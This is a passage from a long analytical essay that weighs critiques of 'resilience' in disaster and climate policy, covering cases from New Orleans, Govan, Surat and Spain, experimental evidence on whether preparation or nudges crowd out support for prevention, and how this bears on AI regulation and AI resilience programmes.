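This counts against the claim that resilience planning is conservative by nature. It is weaker evidence about what happens to people, because the scores measure how fully a city wrote about justice. A strategy could earn a full point for a long passage on evictions even if the city's landlords evicted as many tenants as before. The close agreement between the two readers shows that they understood the texts in the same way, but they did not check who got housing.

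### Did the language cause the outcomes?

Resilience policy may have had little to do with what happened in New Orleans. Tierney describes the disaster system there as ostensibly organised around resilience, and federal science advisers had adopted the idea by 2005. But the wage law was suspended in the first weeks after the storm, and most of the American resilience programmes she lists came later, including a presidential directive in 2011 and the Rockefeller programme in 2013.

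There is also a rival explanation. *Neoliberal Hurricane* (2007) describes how, in the days after the flood, conservative think tanks began to frame the disaster in a way that would limit its political damage and financial cost and extend the neoliberal project. McKeown and colleagues needed to find this sort of organised promotion for resilience, but in New Orleans the think tanks were promoting market reforms that didn't depend on the idea of resilience.

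Fainstein describes a similar pattern in New York. After the September 11 attacks, the authorities protected the developer Larry Silverstein from any financial loss and gave him the right to rebuild on the World Trade Center site. After the financial crash, the federal government rescued banks headquartered in the city but failed to stop mortgage foreclosures. Fainstein doesn't attribute either decision to a resilience plan.

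After Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, Mayor Michael Bloomberg published *A Stronger, More Resilient New York*. The plan included a huge property development on the East River, next to the financial district, that would supposedly act as a flood barrier and pay for itself. Fainstein would have started with the low-income households in fragile housing on the barrier islands off Queens and along the Brooklyn waterfront. Property owners and financiers had done well in earlier crises without a resilience plan, so it is hard to blame the word "resilience" for the East River proposal. The word may still have helped, since a mayor can defend a property development more easily if it also protects against flooding.

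Resilience became more closely linked to private contractors after Katrina. Tierney sat on a national committee that the Department of Homeland Security had asked to report on building community resilience through partnerships between government and business. She thought the department clearly assumed that such partnerships should be the main way to build it. The committee's report came out in 2011, too late to explain the recovery contracts of 2005, but it shows that officials were tying resilience to a method that had already gone badly in New Orleans.

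Fitzgibbons and Mitchell suggest using their data to compare resilience plans with plans that cities wrote under other headings, such as sustainability. If the resilience plans addressed justice at least as much, critics would have less reason to object to the label. Comparing who received homes and money under each kind of plan would be more informative, but it would take years.

Defenders of resilience also reply that it can include transformation. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Address power imbalances to foster equitable resilience* calls for resilience-building to be fair, and warns that people who benefit from the status quo often try to slow down wider change. Tierney partly agrees. She doesn't think the concept is useless or that it rules out transformative and emancipatory action.

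The reply refutes the claim that resilience must favour the existing order, but it leaves open what a particular programme will change, and for whom. New Orleans changed a great deal after 2005, and the changes harmed public housing tenants, among others. Fainstein's fairer alternative is that if a poor community ought to leave exposed land, the government should first develop a new place that its residents can move to together. She concedes that this is very costly and that most politicians regard spending so much on poor people as impossible. Whether the plan is called "resilience" would probably not change their view.

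## What do the critics propose instead?

Fainstein's planned move to safer ground is unusual among the critics' alternatives because it has an obvious price. Most of the others concern who should have power over a town's future, and it is harder to see what they would change in daily life there. The critics need alternatives because objecting hasn't got them far. According to *The Evolution of Resilience*, pessimistic critique has not slowed the spread of resilience and has only widened the gap between critical theory and policy.

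Some critics would replace resilience with another concept, others would rebuild it, and a few would reject it altogether. All of them ask something of the people they want to help, so their questions about burdens and power also apply to their own proposals.

### Resourcefulness

MacKinnon and Derickson object that outsiders set the goals of resilience. Their alternative, resourcefulness, focuses on what people need to set their own goals, and it has four elements. Communities need resources, including money, spare time and the ability to organise. They need technical skills, such as reading a budget or objecting to a planning application. They also need their own "folk" knowledge, the shared experience from which people build a view of how their town works and how it might work differently. Finally, they need recognition, which means that others treat them as a group with standing and that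 they have the confidence to act like one.

In the river town, a resilience officer might give the tenants a siren and a flood course. Someone following MacKinnon and Derickson would pay for an office, a surveyor and a solicitor, and let the tenants decide what to ask for. Derickson and Routledge (2015), in *Resourcing Scholar-Activism*, call this an interim politics because its only commitment is to everyone taking a full part in imagining the future, which it leaves open.

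This could still be a lot of work for the tenants. If ten of them each give four hours a week, that adds up to 2,080 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job. MacKinnon and Derickson recognise this problem by counting spare time as a resource, but people with two jobs don't have it. A programme can avoid shifting the burden by paying someone to do the work. If it instead trains residents and waits for volunteers, it does much the same as the flood policies that critics dislike.

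### A project in Govan

Derickson and Routledge describe an attempt to apply the idea in Govan, a former shipbuilding district of Glasgow that ranked among the most deprived 5 per cent of areas in Scotland. Derickson spent months with an inquiry group that community organisations had set up to develop the ideas of resilience and self-reliance. She was uneasy about those goals, which reminded her of governments that give people responsibility without power. They also didn't match what she heard in meetings, where residents and local leaders seemed to want something closer to self-determination.

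She raised this once the group knew her well enough. Its members were interested and helped her develop the idea of a resourceful community, but they kept the word "resilience" and apparently saw no need to choose between the two.

The academics offered help with designing research and writing grant applications, as well as student projects and professional workshop facilitators. Routledge and others ran workshops that used theatre and discussion to bring together anti-poverty and environmental campaigners of different ages and classes. The campaigners never fully settled their disagreement about how to achieve change. One participant said she had begun to see herself as an "active subject of change". Derickson and Routledge judged the workshops necessary but insufficient for building a campaign, because activists in Govan still had little money or political influence.

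This partly answers the worry about burdens, because a volunteer doesn't have to write a grant application if a salaried academic does. But the application may be rejected, and academics can leave, as Derickson and Routledge acknowledge. Their evidence is also mostly their own reflection on the work. It covers relationships and ideas but includes no figures on whether Govan ended up with more money, better housing or more say over either.

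The word "resourcefulness" is a problem too. In *Tea in the Pot*, Feeney concluded that the Govan women's group of that name had brought significant benefits to its members and the wider community on very limited resources. That is what "resourceful" means in ordinary English. A minister who hears how much the group does with so little may decide that it needs no more, which is how Tracie Washington feared people would respond to "resilient". In *Can resilience be redeemed?*, DeVerteuil and Golubchikov (2016) point out that governments can co-opt resourcefulness as easily as resilience. A study of Glasgow's community gardens co-written by McMaster similarly found that the gardens met social needs and gave people more control, but it could not separate them from the austerity policies around them.

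### From resilience to transformation

In his 2011 book *Adaptation to Climate Change*, the geographer Mark Pelling keeps resilience but treats it as the most modest of three kinds of change. With resilience, people alter their techniques or organisation so that existing activities can continue. With transition, they claim rights they already have in law, or make officials carry out neglected duties. Transformation changes the political and economic rules that determine who is secure.

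In the river town, resilience would mean moving the fuse boxes upstairs. Transition might mean taking the landlord to court over repairs the law already requires. Transformation would mean a new law on secure tenancies, or public ownership of the low ground.

Transition is the most useful of these ideas for judging a programme, because a researcher can find out whether a legal duty exists and whether anyone enforces it. "Transformation" is easy to put in a strategy but hard to check. However, transition works only where people have rights to claim. English householders, who have no legal right to a flood defence, would need to change the law first.

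The scheme describes how deep a change goes, but leaves open who decides what is transformed. A deep change can hurt the people it was supposed to help. The overhaul of New Orleans's schools after Katrina changed the rules of a whole institution, and many critics of resilience would call it an injustice. Pelling wants wide participation, and *Resilience as the policing of critique* quotes him on including even "apparently weak or marginal actors". Wide participation would make decisions fairer, but it might prevent transformation. If most voters in the river town own houses on the hill, they may well vote against secure tenancies for people on the low ground.

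It's also unclear whether small changes lead to large ones. Tenants who have won a case about repairs know how to organise and may go on to demand longer leases, or they may stop coming to meetings once the repairs are done.

### Negotiating the goals

In *Negotiated resilience*, Harris, Chu and Ziervogel (2017) accept many of the criticisms but want to keep the concept. They propose treating resilience as a continuing negotiation, with no fixed goal and no expectation that everyone will agree. Their example is a river catchment that supplies one community with drinking water and another with fish, while a nearby city uses it for recreation and for industries that may pollute it. Defining a resilient catchment requires deciding whose use comes first. Harris and colleagues want people to argue about that openly, with the affected communities taking part, and to consider compensation for those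 who lose out.

In *Inserting rights and justice into urban resilience*, Ziervogel, Pelling and colleagues (2017) make negotiation one part of a larger proposal. They suggest that cities should make the rights of their citizens resilient, rather than their physical and ecological infrastructure. By that standard, a plan that kept the power station dry by clearing a settlement of poor migrants would count as a failure.

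Harris and colleagues use Surat, an industrial city in western India that often floods, as one example of negotiation in practice. The Rockefeller Foundation began supporting resilience planning there in 2009, before its 100 Resilient Cities programme. A 14-member committee ran the process. It included heads of municipal departments, state disaster officials, academics, representatives of local NGOs and members of the regional chamber of commerce.

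Over about two years, the committee laid maps of neighbourhoods, roads and railways over climate projections, commissioned surveys of vulnerability, and argued about priorities. It presented its findings to the wider community in April 2011. Members discussed better gauges and pumps to protect factories, and held what Harris and colleagues call "minor conversations" about basic services for new migrants. The committee also recommended pilot projects, including a design competition for low-income areas at risk of flooding and a database that combined flood forecasts with data on vulnerable residents.

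Harris and colleagues admit that the committee did not represent all the city's interests, and say that people generally didn't see this as a problem because the municipality had a reputation for good government. They still describe the effort as negotiated "through and through", because they define negotiation very broadly, to include informal bargaining and even avoidance. Almost every plan is negotiated by that definition, including one that a mayor and a developer agree on in private.

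The definition is useful for studying politics, but as a proposal it needs a stricter test, such as whether the people most likely to be flooded could change or block a decision. Nothing in the account of Surat suggests that new migrants could. The plan may still have benefited them, because it later helped the city find money for backup water pipes and community health centres. But critics of expert-led resilience could hardly accept good decisions as a defence of an unrepresentative committee.

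### Refusing to be vaccinated

The geographer Maria Kaika has less faith in negotiation. *Don't call me resilient again!* (Kaika, 2017) describes how residents of Roșia Montană in Romania accepted an invitation to discuss a planned mine with the company and the state. They soon found that they could choose only how they would be compensated for losing their livelihoods and surroundings. They concluded that taking part made the mine look legitimate, and refused to be included.

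Kaika criticizes the New Urban Agenda, which the UN's Habitat III conference discussed in Quito in 2016. Its goal is safe, resilient, sustainable and inclusive cities, and it relies heavily on indicators and "smart" technology to achieve this. Kaika compares this approach to an Amsterdam designer's birdhouse that glows green and offers free Wi-Fi when the air is clean. A newspaper asked whether such birdhouses could improve the city's air, and she thinks they plainly could not.

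She argues that powerful people hand down resilience and the other three goals to people in need without addressing the causes of that need. At best, she says, such goals act like a vaccine that lets people tolerate larger doses of inequality and environmental damage in future. The metaphor is slightly flawed, because vaccines also reduce the spread of many diseases, and one eradicated smallpox, so vaccination can protect people by acting on the source of harm.

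Kaika proposes "dissensus", or open disagreement. She argues that officials and researchers should track where conflicts break out and who starts them, and treat those conflicts as "living indicators" of what needs attention. Her clearest example is the PAH, a Spanish organisation formed in 2009 to support people whom banks were evicting over mortgage debts. Its members fight evictions in court, gather in numbers to physically block them, and move evicted families into empty bank-owned buildings.

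So the PAH gives families immediate help by housing them, but it refuses terms that let the bank evict people and then consult them about housing. This partly answers the worry that rejecting resilience leaves people exposed. But the method also places burdens on members that Kaika doesn't consider. They spend their days in court and blocking evictions at people's doors, and a family that occupies a bank's building takes on a legal risk soon after losing its home.

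The cost to citizens is more obvious in her Greek example. When the government put Thessaloniki's public water company up for sale, a citizens' initiative called K136 tried to buy it by asking each citizen to contribute €136. A family of four would have paid €544 for control of something the public already owned. Kaika admires how this turned citizens into decision-makers, and it did offer them power in return for their money. It also came close to what critics mean by burden-shifting, except that people could refuse. The Greek privatisation agency ruled the bid illegal. By Kaika's account, a court case and a well-publicised referendum stopped the sale, and neither required households to buy anything.

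Kaika chose cases in which people had organised well and, in Spain and Greece, won something. These cases show that refusal can work, but a fair test would include places where people refused to negotiate and got neither the compensation nor the change they wanted.

### When officials already admit that they don't know

Kaika and *Resilience as the policing of critique* would both start from disputes that people are already having. The latter gives a theoretical reason, which begins with what critics usually do. When an official claims to know what is good for everyone, the critic shows that this knowledge is partial and serves somebody's interests, and the official loses authority.

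The method works against officials who claim certainty, but many people who work on resilience begin by conceding that nobody fully understands the system. They ask fishermen or slum residents what they know, try out a policy, and learn from surprises. If a critic proves that the council's flood model ignores tenants' experience, the council may just invite the critic to its next workshop. The article draws on Kevin Grove's point that officials at such workshops will welcome some kinds of knowledge more than others. They can use a tenant's knowledge of which drain gets blocked, but they can't do much with her belief that the landlord shouldn't own the low ground.

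*Towards a crisis of resilience* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that resilience is hard to oppose because the concept is fluid and sounds vaguely progressive, like "inclusion" or "empowerment". Critics would face this problem even if officials claimed to know everything.

The article proposes an approach from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski, which it calls pragmatist. Researchers begin with the complaints people make in everyday disputes and the standards of fairness they appeal to, instead of bringing their own theory of justice. Then they help people compare their situation with that of others and look for shared explanations. Suppose a tenant is furious about mould after a flood. A researcher puts her in touch with tenants in four other towns, they discover that they all have short leases, and they campaign together to change the law. The article argues that resilience practice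 blocks this move from local complaints to shared explanations by treating each place as unique and all knowledge as local.

This explains well why some criticism has little effect, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem. The article concedes that the older kind of critique is convincing where a resilience programme really does work as neoliberal government. Officials can also admit that their knowledge is incomplete without admitting anything about their interests. The no-bid contracts Tierney described in New Orleans would be just as embarrassing to an agency that was modest about its forecasts.

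A researcher who starts from people's complaints still has to choose between them. The landlord has a grievance too, perhaps that new flood maps have cut the value of his houses, and he will also appeal to fairness. If she helps the tenants and not him, she is relying on a theory of justice. Helping them may be right, but she would have to defend that choice with the kind of general argument that the pragmatist approach was supposed to make less necessary.

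### Surviving long enough to resist

DeVerteuil and Golubchikov think critics would be foolish to give up the concept of resilience. They begin from the geographer Cindi Katz's distinction between resilience, reworking and resistance. Resilience is getting by and looking after one another in conditions that people can't change. Reworking alters those conditions enough to make life more workable, and resistance confronts the injustice that causes them.

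Their first argument is that resilience can sustain practices that don't follow the market. Social housing, religious charities that refuse state money and legally protected local welfare in California have all survived decades of pressure. This is awkward for anyone who objects to preserving the status quo. Social housing is part of the status quo too, so whether preservation is a fault depends on what is being preserved and who wants it gone.

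DeVerteuil and Golubchikov also reject the idea that resilience is passive. A charity that stays in a neighbourhood while rents rise around it has to plan, find money and make allies. They also argue that people have to survive before they can resist. Tenants who have already left a district can't do much to stop developers from taking it over. They warn that there could be social collapse if nobody fills the gaps left by a retreating state, and they don't think ideological purity is worth that.

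A campaigner on fuel poverty made the same case to Diprose more simply, arguing that people whose society damages their health need some way to respond. Someone in a cold flat needs heating this winter, whatever happens to energy policy. She can reject the word "resilient" without harm and still accept the insulation she needs. Most critics who reject resilience don't ask her to refuse the insulation, but Neocleous defines resilience as the opposite of resistance, which leaves him little room to explain why she should accept that help.

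DeVerteuil and Golubchikov call resilience a "politics of necessity" that works slowly and on a small scale, and they accept that governments can use it to hide their own neglect. They argue that people need more resilience of "the right kind", but they don't give a rule for recognising it in advance.

Even if resilience comes before resistance, it may not lead to it. People have to survive in order to resist, but many survive for decades without resisting anything. Diprose grants that resilience can sometimes complement resistance, but her worry about postponed demands remains. Comparing trained and untrained residents over several years could help settle the matter.

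## Does preparing for a harm weaken efforts to prevent it?

Following trained and untrained residents would take several years, but climate researchers have run quicker versions of the test. They tell people about ways to cope with climate change, or offer them an easy measure, and then ask whether they still want the government to cut emissions. A fall in support would be evidence of crowding out, which happens when people support one response to a problem less, or put less effort into it, because another is available. This can happen even if no one comes to accept the harm, as with the tenant who still wants an embankment but never gets round to the petition.

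### The taboo on adaptation

In climate policy, prevention mostly means cutting greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation), while adaptation means measures such as building sea walls and planting crops that survive drought. Environmentalists were long wary of adaptation. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. quotes an article in *The Economist* that likened their view of it to putting out a fire on the Titanic, which was desirable but less important than changing course. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, had opposed adaptation in his book *Earth in the Balance*. He told the magazine, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", and said he had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

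Pielke had been arguing for this change for years. In February 2007 he, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz published "Lifting the taboo on adaptation" in *Nature*. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they held that building resilient societies and encouraging sustainable development would do more to secure people's future than cutting emissions alone. One reason they gave was that emissions cuts take a long time to affect the climate, and storms arrive in the meantime. In *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008), Pielke described the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for emissions cuts as one of the most "insidious" in the debate.

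At least one reader took the *Nature* article the way environmentalists had feared. A blogger, Peter (2007), reprinted it with the comment that we can't stop or alter climate change and must learn to live with reality, although the article had called for both adaptation and emissions cuts. Peter may have given up on prevention before he read it, so we can't tell from this anecdote whether the article changed his mind.

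SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, a guide to the debate about artificially cooling the planet, notes that adaptation has since become an accepted part of climate strategy. Countries might still have cut emissions faster if they had talked less about adapting, so this acceptance doesn't prove that the original fear was mistaken.

Preparing for a harm could either weaken or strengthen efforts to prevent it. Psychologists call the first effect risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take less care, as a driver might with a seat belt. Economists call a version of this moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks because someone else will pay. Psychologists call the second effect risk salience, in which hearing about protection reminds people of the danger, so they want more done about its source.

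### How much crowding out would be too much?

Suppose a harm has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost 100. The expected loss is 10 a year. A resilience programme that cuts the cost to 60 reduces the expected loss to 6 a year.

If people relax and prevention weakens, the harm becomes more likely and some of the gain from preparing disappears. When preparation cuts the damage to 60, the whole gain is gone once the chance of the harm reaches 16.7 per cent, because the expected damage is then 10, the same as without preparation. A weaker programme that cuts the damage only to 95 can offset a much smaller increase in the chance of harm, up to 10.5 per cent (10 divided by 95).

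More generally, if a programme removes a share *r* of the loss, the chance of the harm can rise by a proportion of *r*/(1 − *r*) before the expected loss is as high as it was without the programme. The chance can rise by two-thirds if the programme removes 40 per cent of the loss, but by only about 5 per cent if it removes 5 per cent. The most worrying programmes are therefore those that greatly reassure people while reducing the loss only slightly.

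The programme's cost lowers the limit. If the better programme costs 2 a year, the limit falls from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent. The weaker one saves only 0.5 a year even if nobody relaxes, so it may not be worth buying.

Weaker prevention can also save money, and those savings should be counted. If houses in the river town can now take a flood with little damage, the council may be right to spend less on the embankment. Crowding out does harm when people overestimate how much the programme helps them, or when the people who worry less about prevention live safely on the hill while others get flooded.

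### What happens when people read about adaptation?

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology. The versions described it as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions, or make farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates who read either of the others, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The result did not recur in a second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings.

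Neither experiment produced evidence that talking about adaptation reduces support for emissions cuts. But the evidence that it raises support is weak, because the effect appeared in only one political group in one of the two experiments. Subsidising irrigation is also much easier to support than, say, a fuel tax.

Howell and colleagues (2016) ran a broader test on 800 members of the British public in the summer of 2014. They first asked how worried people were about climate change. Each person then read one of four texts, which covered either cutting emissions or adapting and focused on either individual or government action. Afterwards, participants answered questions on six topics, including their support for policies to cut emissions and whether they would worry less about cutting emissions if the government was adapting.

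On average, the texts made no difference to any of the six. Among people who weren't very worried at the start, those who read the adaptation text believed more in climate change and supported emissions cuts more than those who read the mitigation text. Among those who were already worried, the mitigation text tended to do better. Howell and colleagues stressed that these differences were weak compared with the effect of people's prior concern. Because everyone read about one response or the other, the experiment would not have detected a drop in support that both texts caused equally.

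*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) closes that gap with a 2023 survey of 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers. One group watched a 90-second video that presented cover crops, which farmers plant to protect the soil, as a way to make a farm more resilient. A second group watched a version that presented them as a way to reduce emissions, and a third saw no video. All the farmers then rated a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions on a seven-point scale.

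Among the 369 farmers in the main analysis, the average rating was 4.47 without a video and 4.92 after the adaptation video, a fairly small difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The share in favour was 54 per cent without a video and 75 per cent after the adaptation video. The average after the mitigation video was 4.80, which was not statistically distinguishable from either of the other groups. The adaptation video also made farmers more concerned about the effects of climate change in their own area, as would be expected from risk salience, but it didn't win over those who strongly opposed the agreement.

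Byfuglien and colleagues also checked whether the farmers applied for a cover crop subsidy that year. About half had said they intended to, but only 16 per cent did, and the videos made no difference. This is a good reason to be cautious about all experiments of this kind that measure only opinions.

Other results are similar or show no clear direction. Byfuglien and colleagues cite Urban and colleagues (2021), who ran five experiments across four countries and found in two of them that thinking about adaptation first made people more favourable to emissions cuts. They also count Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, as evidence for risk salience. That study told people what adapting would cost, which might make prevention look like better value.

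*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found that average support for cutting emissions didn't change when a sample of 2,509 US residents received balanced information about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. This should be a harder test of whether preparation weakens prevention, because solar geoengineering promises relief without any change to emissions and so ought to tempt people to stop worrying about them.

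All of these researchers gave people something to read or watch, but the critics of resilience are talking about people who have actually prepared. The evidence on those people is older and less reassuring. The psychologist Elke Weber found in the 1990s that American farmers who had changed their methods to cope with climate change were less supportive of government climate policy. Weber attributed this to single-action bias, in which doing one thing about a danger reduces the fear that would have led a person to do more. But the farmers chose whether to adapt, and those who disliked government action may have been more willing to look after themselves.

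### A nudge against a carbon tax

The best evidence for crowding out comes from research on nudges rather than adaptation. Nudges are small changes to how people face a choice, such as enrolling them in a scheme unless they opt out. Supporters like them because they cost little and forbid nothing. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* tests whether nudges undermine stronger policies. It mentions a 2017 complaint by the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to make nudges popular, that the only reference given for this worry was an opinion article.

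Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) responded with six experiments. In the first, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject it. Others were also offered a nudge that would put households on a renewable energy plan by default, and could choose either policy, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when it was the only option and 55 per cent when the nudge was also available.

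A nudge drew support away from the tax only when it dealt with the same problem. To check whether people just don't like approving two policies at once, the researchers ran a version of the experiment with a tax that they described as more painful. The green energy nudge reduced support for this tax from 45 to 26 per cent, but a nudge about pension saving left support at 44 per cent.

In another experiment, merely deciding on the nudge first reduced support for the tax from 61 to 43 per cent. The researchers repeated this with 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. The graduates' support fell from 76 to 59 per cent.

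Across the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, almost exactly the size of the effect on the Norwegian farmers but in the opposite direction.

The two results can be reconciled. A video about protecting a farm from climate change begins with the bad news that the farm is in danger, whereas the nudge seemed to offer a painless way to deal with emissions. People in the first experiment rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, although it would do far less. Hagmann and colleagues think this false hope explains the crowding out, and their last experiment supports this explanation. When people considered the nudge first, 60 per cent supported the tax, compared with 72 per cent when the researchers also told them how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge stayed about the same.

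The green energy nudge is a weak form of prevention, which is one reason to be careful about applying this result to resilience. People who choose the nudge may think they have already dealt with emissions, whereas nobody thinks a sea wall reduces emissions. But a minister who presents flood doors as the answer to flooding may similarly lead people to think the problem has been dealt with.

The calculation above gives some idea of when a loss of support this large would matter. Suppose the yearly chance of a harm is 10 per cent with a law and 20 per cent without it, and the harm causes a loss of 100. If the law has a 70 per cent chance of passing, the overall chance of harm is 13 per cent and the expected loss is 13. If a resilience programme reduces the law's chance of passing to 55 per cent, the chance of harm rises to 14.5 per cent. A programme that reduces the loss from the harm to 60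 still leaves people much better off, with an expected loss of 8.7. A programme that reduces it only to 95 leaves them worse off, with an expected loss of about 13.8. The 15-point fall is taken from the first nudge experiment, and a fall of that size in a survey could easily have a smaller effect on a law's prospects, or none.

### Do individual fixes displace systemic ones?

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, build a much larger argument on results like these. Both are behavioural scientists who spent years looking for ways to help individuals make better choices, and now think this was a mistake. They distinguish between seeing a social problem as a matter of how individuals behave (the "i-frame") and seeing it as a matter of the rules and institutions people live under (the "s-frame"). A leaflet about saving energy is an i-frame measure, while a carbon tax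 is an s-frame measure.

Chater and Loewenstein give several reasons to expect measures aimed at individuals to displace systemic reform. People find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once. They also tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that blaming the householder leaves less blame for the energy company, and they explain behaviour by character more readily than by circumstances. Measures aimed at individuals have also had modest effects. Chater and Loewenstein cite a review of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4 percentage points. By the break-even calculation, a measure with so small an effect is worthwhile only if it barely reduces support for other measures.

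Chater and Loewenstein's explanation of who benefits is close to what critics of resilience say about responsibilization. They argue that companies have promoted individual solutions for decades while lobbying against regulation. They compare these companies to slum landlords who blame illness on tenants' poor hygiene. Well-meaning scientists might then encourage the tenants to use soap, when the tenants need a law requiring heating and clean water. David Cameron promoted behavioural economics in a talk the year before he became prime minister, saying it could change people's behaviour in ways that government "bullying" could not. Chater and Loewenstein have since expanded their argument into a book, *It's on You*, which Science Friday excerpted as *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*.

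Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, a team that included both men, tested the argument directly in *Costly Distractions* (2023). Their two experiments, with 1,800 people, covered climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others learned about taxes and mandates. Participants in the first group were more likely to suggest similar policies and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to give money to an organization that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

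But *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in Iran or Australia. In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate policies, which were mostly individual, mostly systemic or an even mix. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public rated only individual policies, rated only systemic ones, or did a science quiz. Support for government climate policy and the belief that major changes to society are necessary were much the same in every group.

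The first experiment had about a hundred people in each group within each country. By a rough calculation, a comparison that small would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in five. The second experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size most of the time, so its result carries more weight. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment found an effect partly because it asked people to propose their own policies, and they may have repeated the kind they had just read about. One result from Ghasemi and colleagues does fit the crowding-out argument. Australians who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy. That is a correlation, and other correlations in the study were in the opposite direction.

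Broader reviews don't settle the dispute. Chater and Loewenstein cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues, which found that taking up a green habit slightly reduces support for environmental policy but increases people's intentions to take other green actions. Werfel (2017) asked households in Japan to report how they saved energy and found that they afterwards became less supportive of a carbon tax. However, Ghasemi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a similar effect disappeared, and even reversed, when people thought about how their actions reflected their values.

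Replying to Chater and Loewenstein in *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, Zhao and Chen (2023) argue that individual measures can and do increase support for systemic reform. For example, someone who has given up flying may want the government to make trains cheaper. Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two kinds of measure can work together, as they have against smoking, with governments using warning labels as well as taxes and bans.

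The larger difficulty for critics of resilience is that this dispute is about individual versus systemic measures, not adaptation versus prevention. An embankment is a systemic measure that adapts to a warming climate, while giving up flying is an individual measure meant to prevent warming. The experiments mostly compare individual prevention with systemic prevention, so they bear more on the flood course that teaches tenants to look after themselves than on resilience in general. Most of Chater and Loewenstein's criticism does not apply to a programme that pays for sea walls.

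### Governments and companies

Preparation could also weaken prevention without changing public opinion. A resilience programme might use up the budget or staff, leading an official to drop a preventive policy that voters still want. Chater and Loewenstein quote the economist Jason Furman's point that policymakers have limited time and attention, so even a good policy may not be worth pursuing if it displaces a better one. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when China and New Zealand relied on isolation and at first didn't push hard on vaccination. Neither response was a nudge, so limited attention is a problem for large government programmes too.

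Some evidence from cities suggests that officials don't have to give up preventing a harm in order to prepare for it. Lee, Yang and Blok, in *Does mitigation shape adaptation?*, found that European cities with more policies to cut emissions also tended to have more policies for adaptation, after accounting for local climate risks and national requirements. But a rich city with many green voters can do both, so we can't tell from the correlation whether such cities would have cut emissions further if they had done less to adapt. English flood policy is ambiguous in the same way, since the state kept building defences while it asked more of householders.

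Companies have a more obvious motive. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggested that firms adopt modest rules of their own to head off stricter ones from the government. In their experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials all became less keen on tough regulation after learning about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

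This result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that experts would not be misled, because activists and officials are the people who normally press for regulation or write it. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), the business school where Malhotra and Monin are professors, Malhotra gave the example of circuit breakers, which halt trading when share prices plunge and might forestall a new tax. A circuit breaker is a very useful resilience measure in the ordinary sense, because it helps a market absorb a shock, but the industry can still use it as an argument against further measures.

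*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, by contrast, reports two studies in which a company's announcement that it would change its practices could increase public support for a law requiring the same change, depending on people's politics. The opposing findings may be compatible. If a company has already adopted a practice, a law requiring its competitors to follow looks reasonable, but a much stricter law looks unnecessary. An industry that wanted to avoid strict rules would therefore benefit from acting early and asking for only modest ones.

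### What about AI?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether hearing about AI resilience changes people's support for regulating AI. The nearest research includes *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals so that researchers can infer which features matter to them. The proposals differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms develop them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. The results can show what sort of regulation people want, but not whether a resilience programme would make them want less regulation.

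*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses European attitudes and finds that support for legal requirements depends heavily on whether people think the EU's existing rules go far enough. Both studies are correlational, but the European one suggests how a resilience programme might crowd out support for regulation, by persuading people that governments are already doing enough.

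The climate experiments suggest that how preparation is described will affect support for prevention. A hospital that trains its staff to expect AI-assisted cyberattacks is giving them bad news, and they may then want stricter controls on AI companies. If a minister presents the same training as a cheaper alternative to those controls, the message is more like the green energy nudge and may weaken support for them. A separate claim is that preventing small AI accidents removes warnings that might lead people to act on larger dangers. That effect would depend on which accidents happen, not on how anyone describes the programme.

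An experiment on AI would be cheap to run and could copy the design of the nudge studies. Researchers could ask one group about a licensing law alone, a second about the same law alongside a resilience programme, and a third about both after telling them how much harm the programme would leave unaddressed. Recruiting legislators' staff as well as voters would be worthwhile, because a few hundred people in government may influence AI rules more than any shift in public opinion.

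## What do AI resilience programmes propose, and what do they take as given?

AI resilience programmes vary widely. One group tests wastewater for new viruses, an AI company offers discounts on its security software, and some researchers want to score countries on their resilience. All of them assume that companies will go on building more capable AI, and aim to help everyone else live with it safely. That assumption may just be a convenient way to divide up the problem, or it may imply that nobody can act on the source of the risk.

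### From a model to a harm

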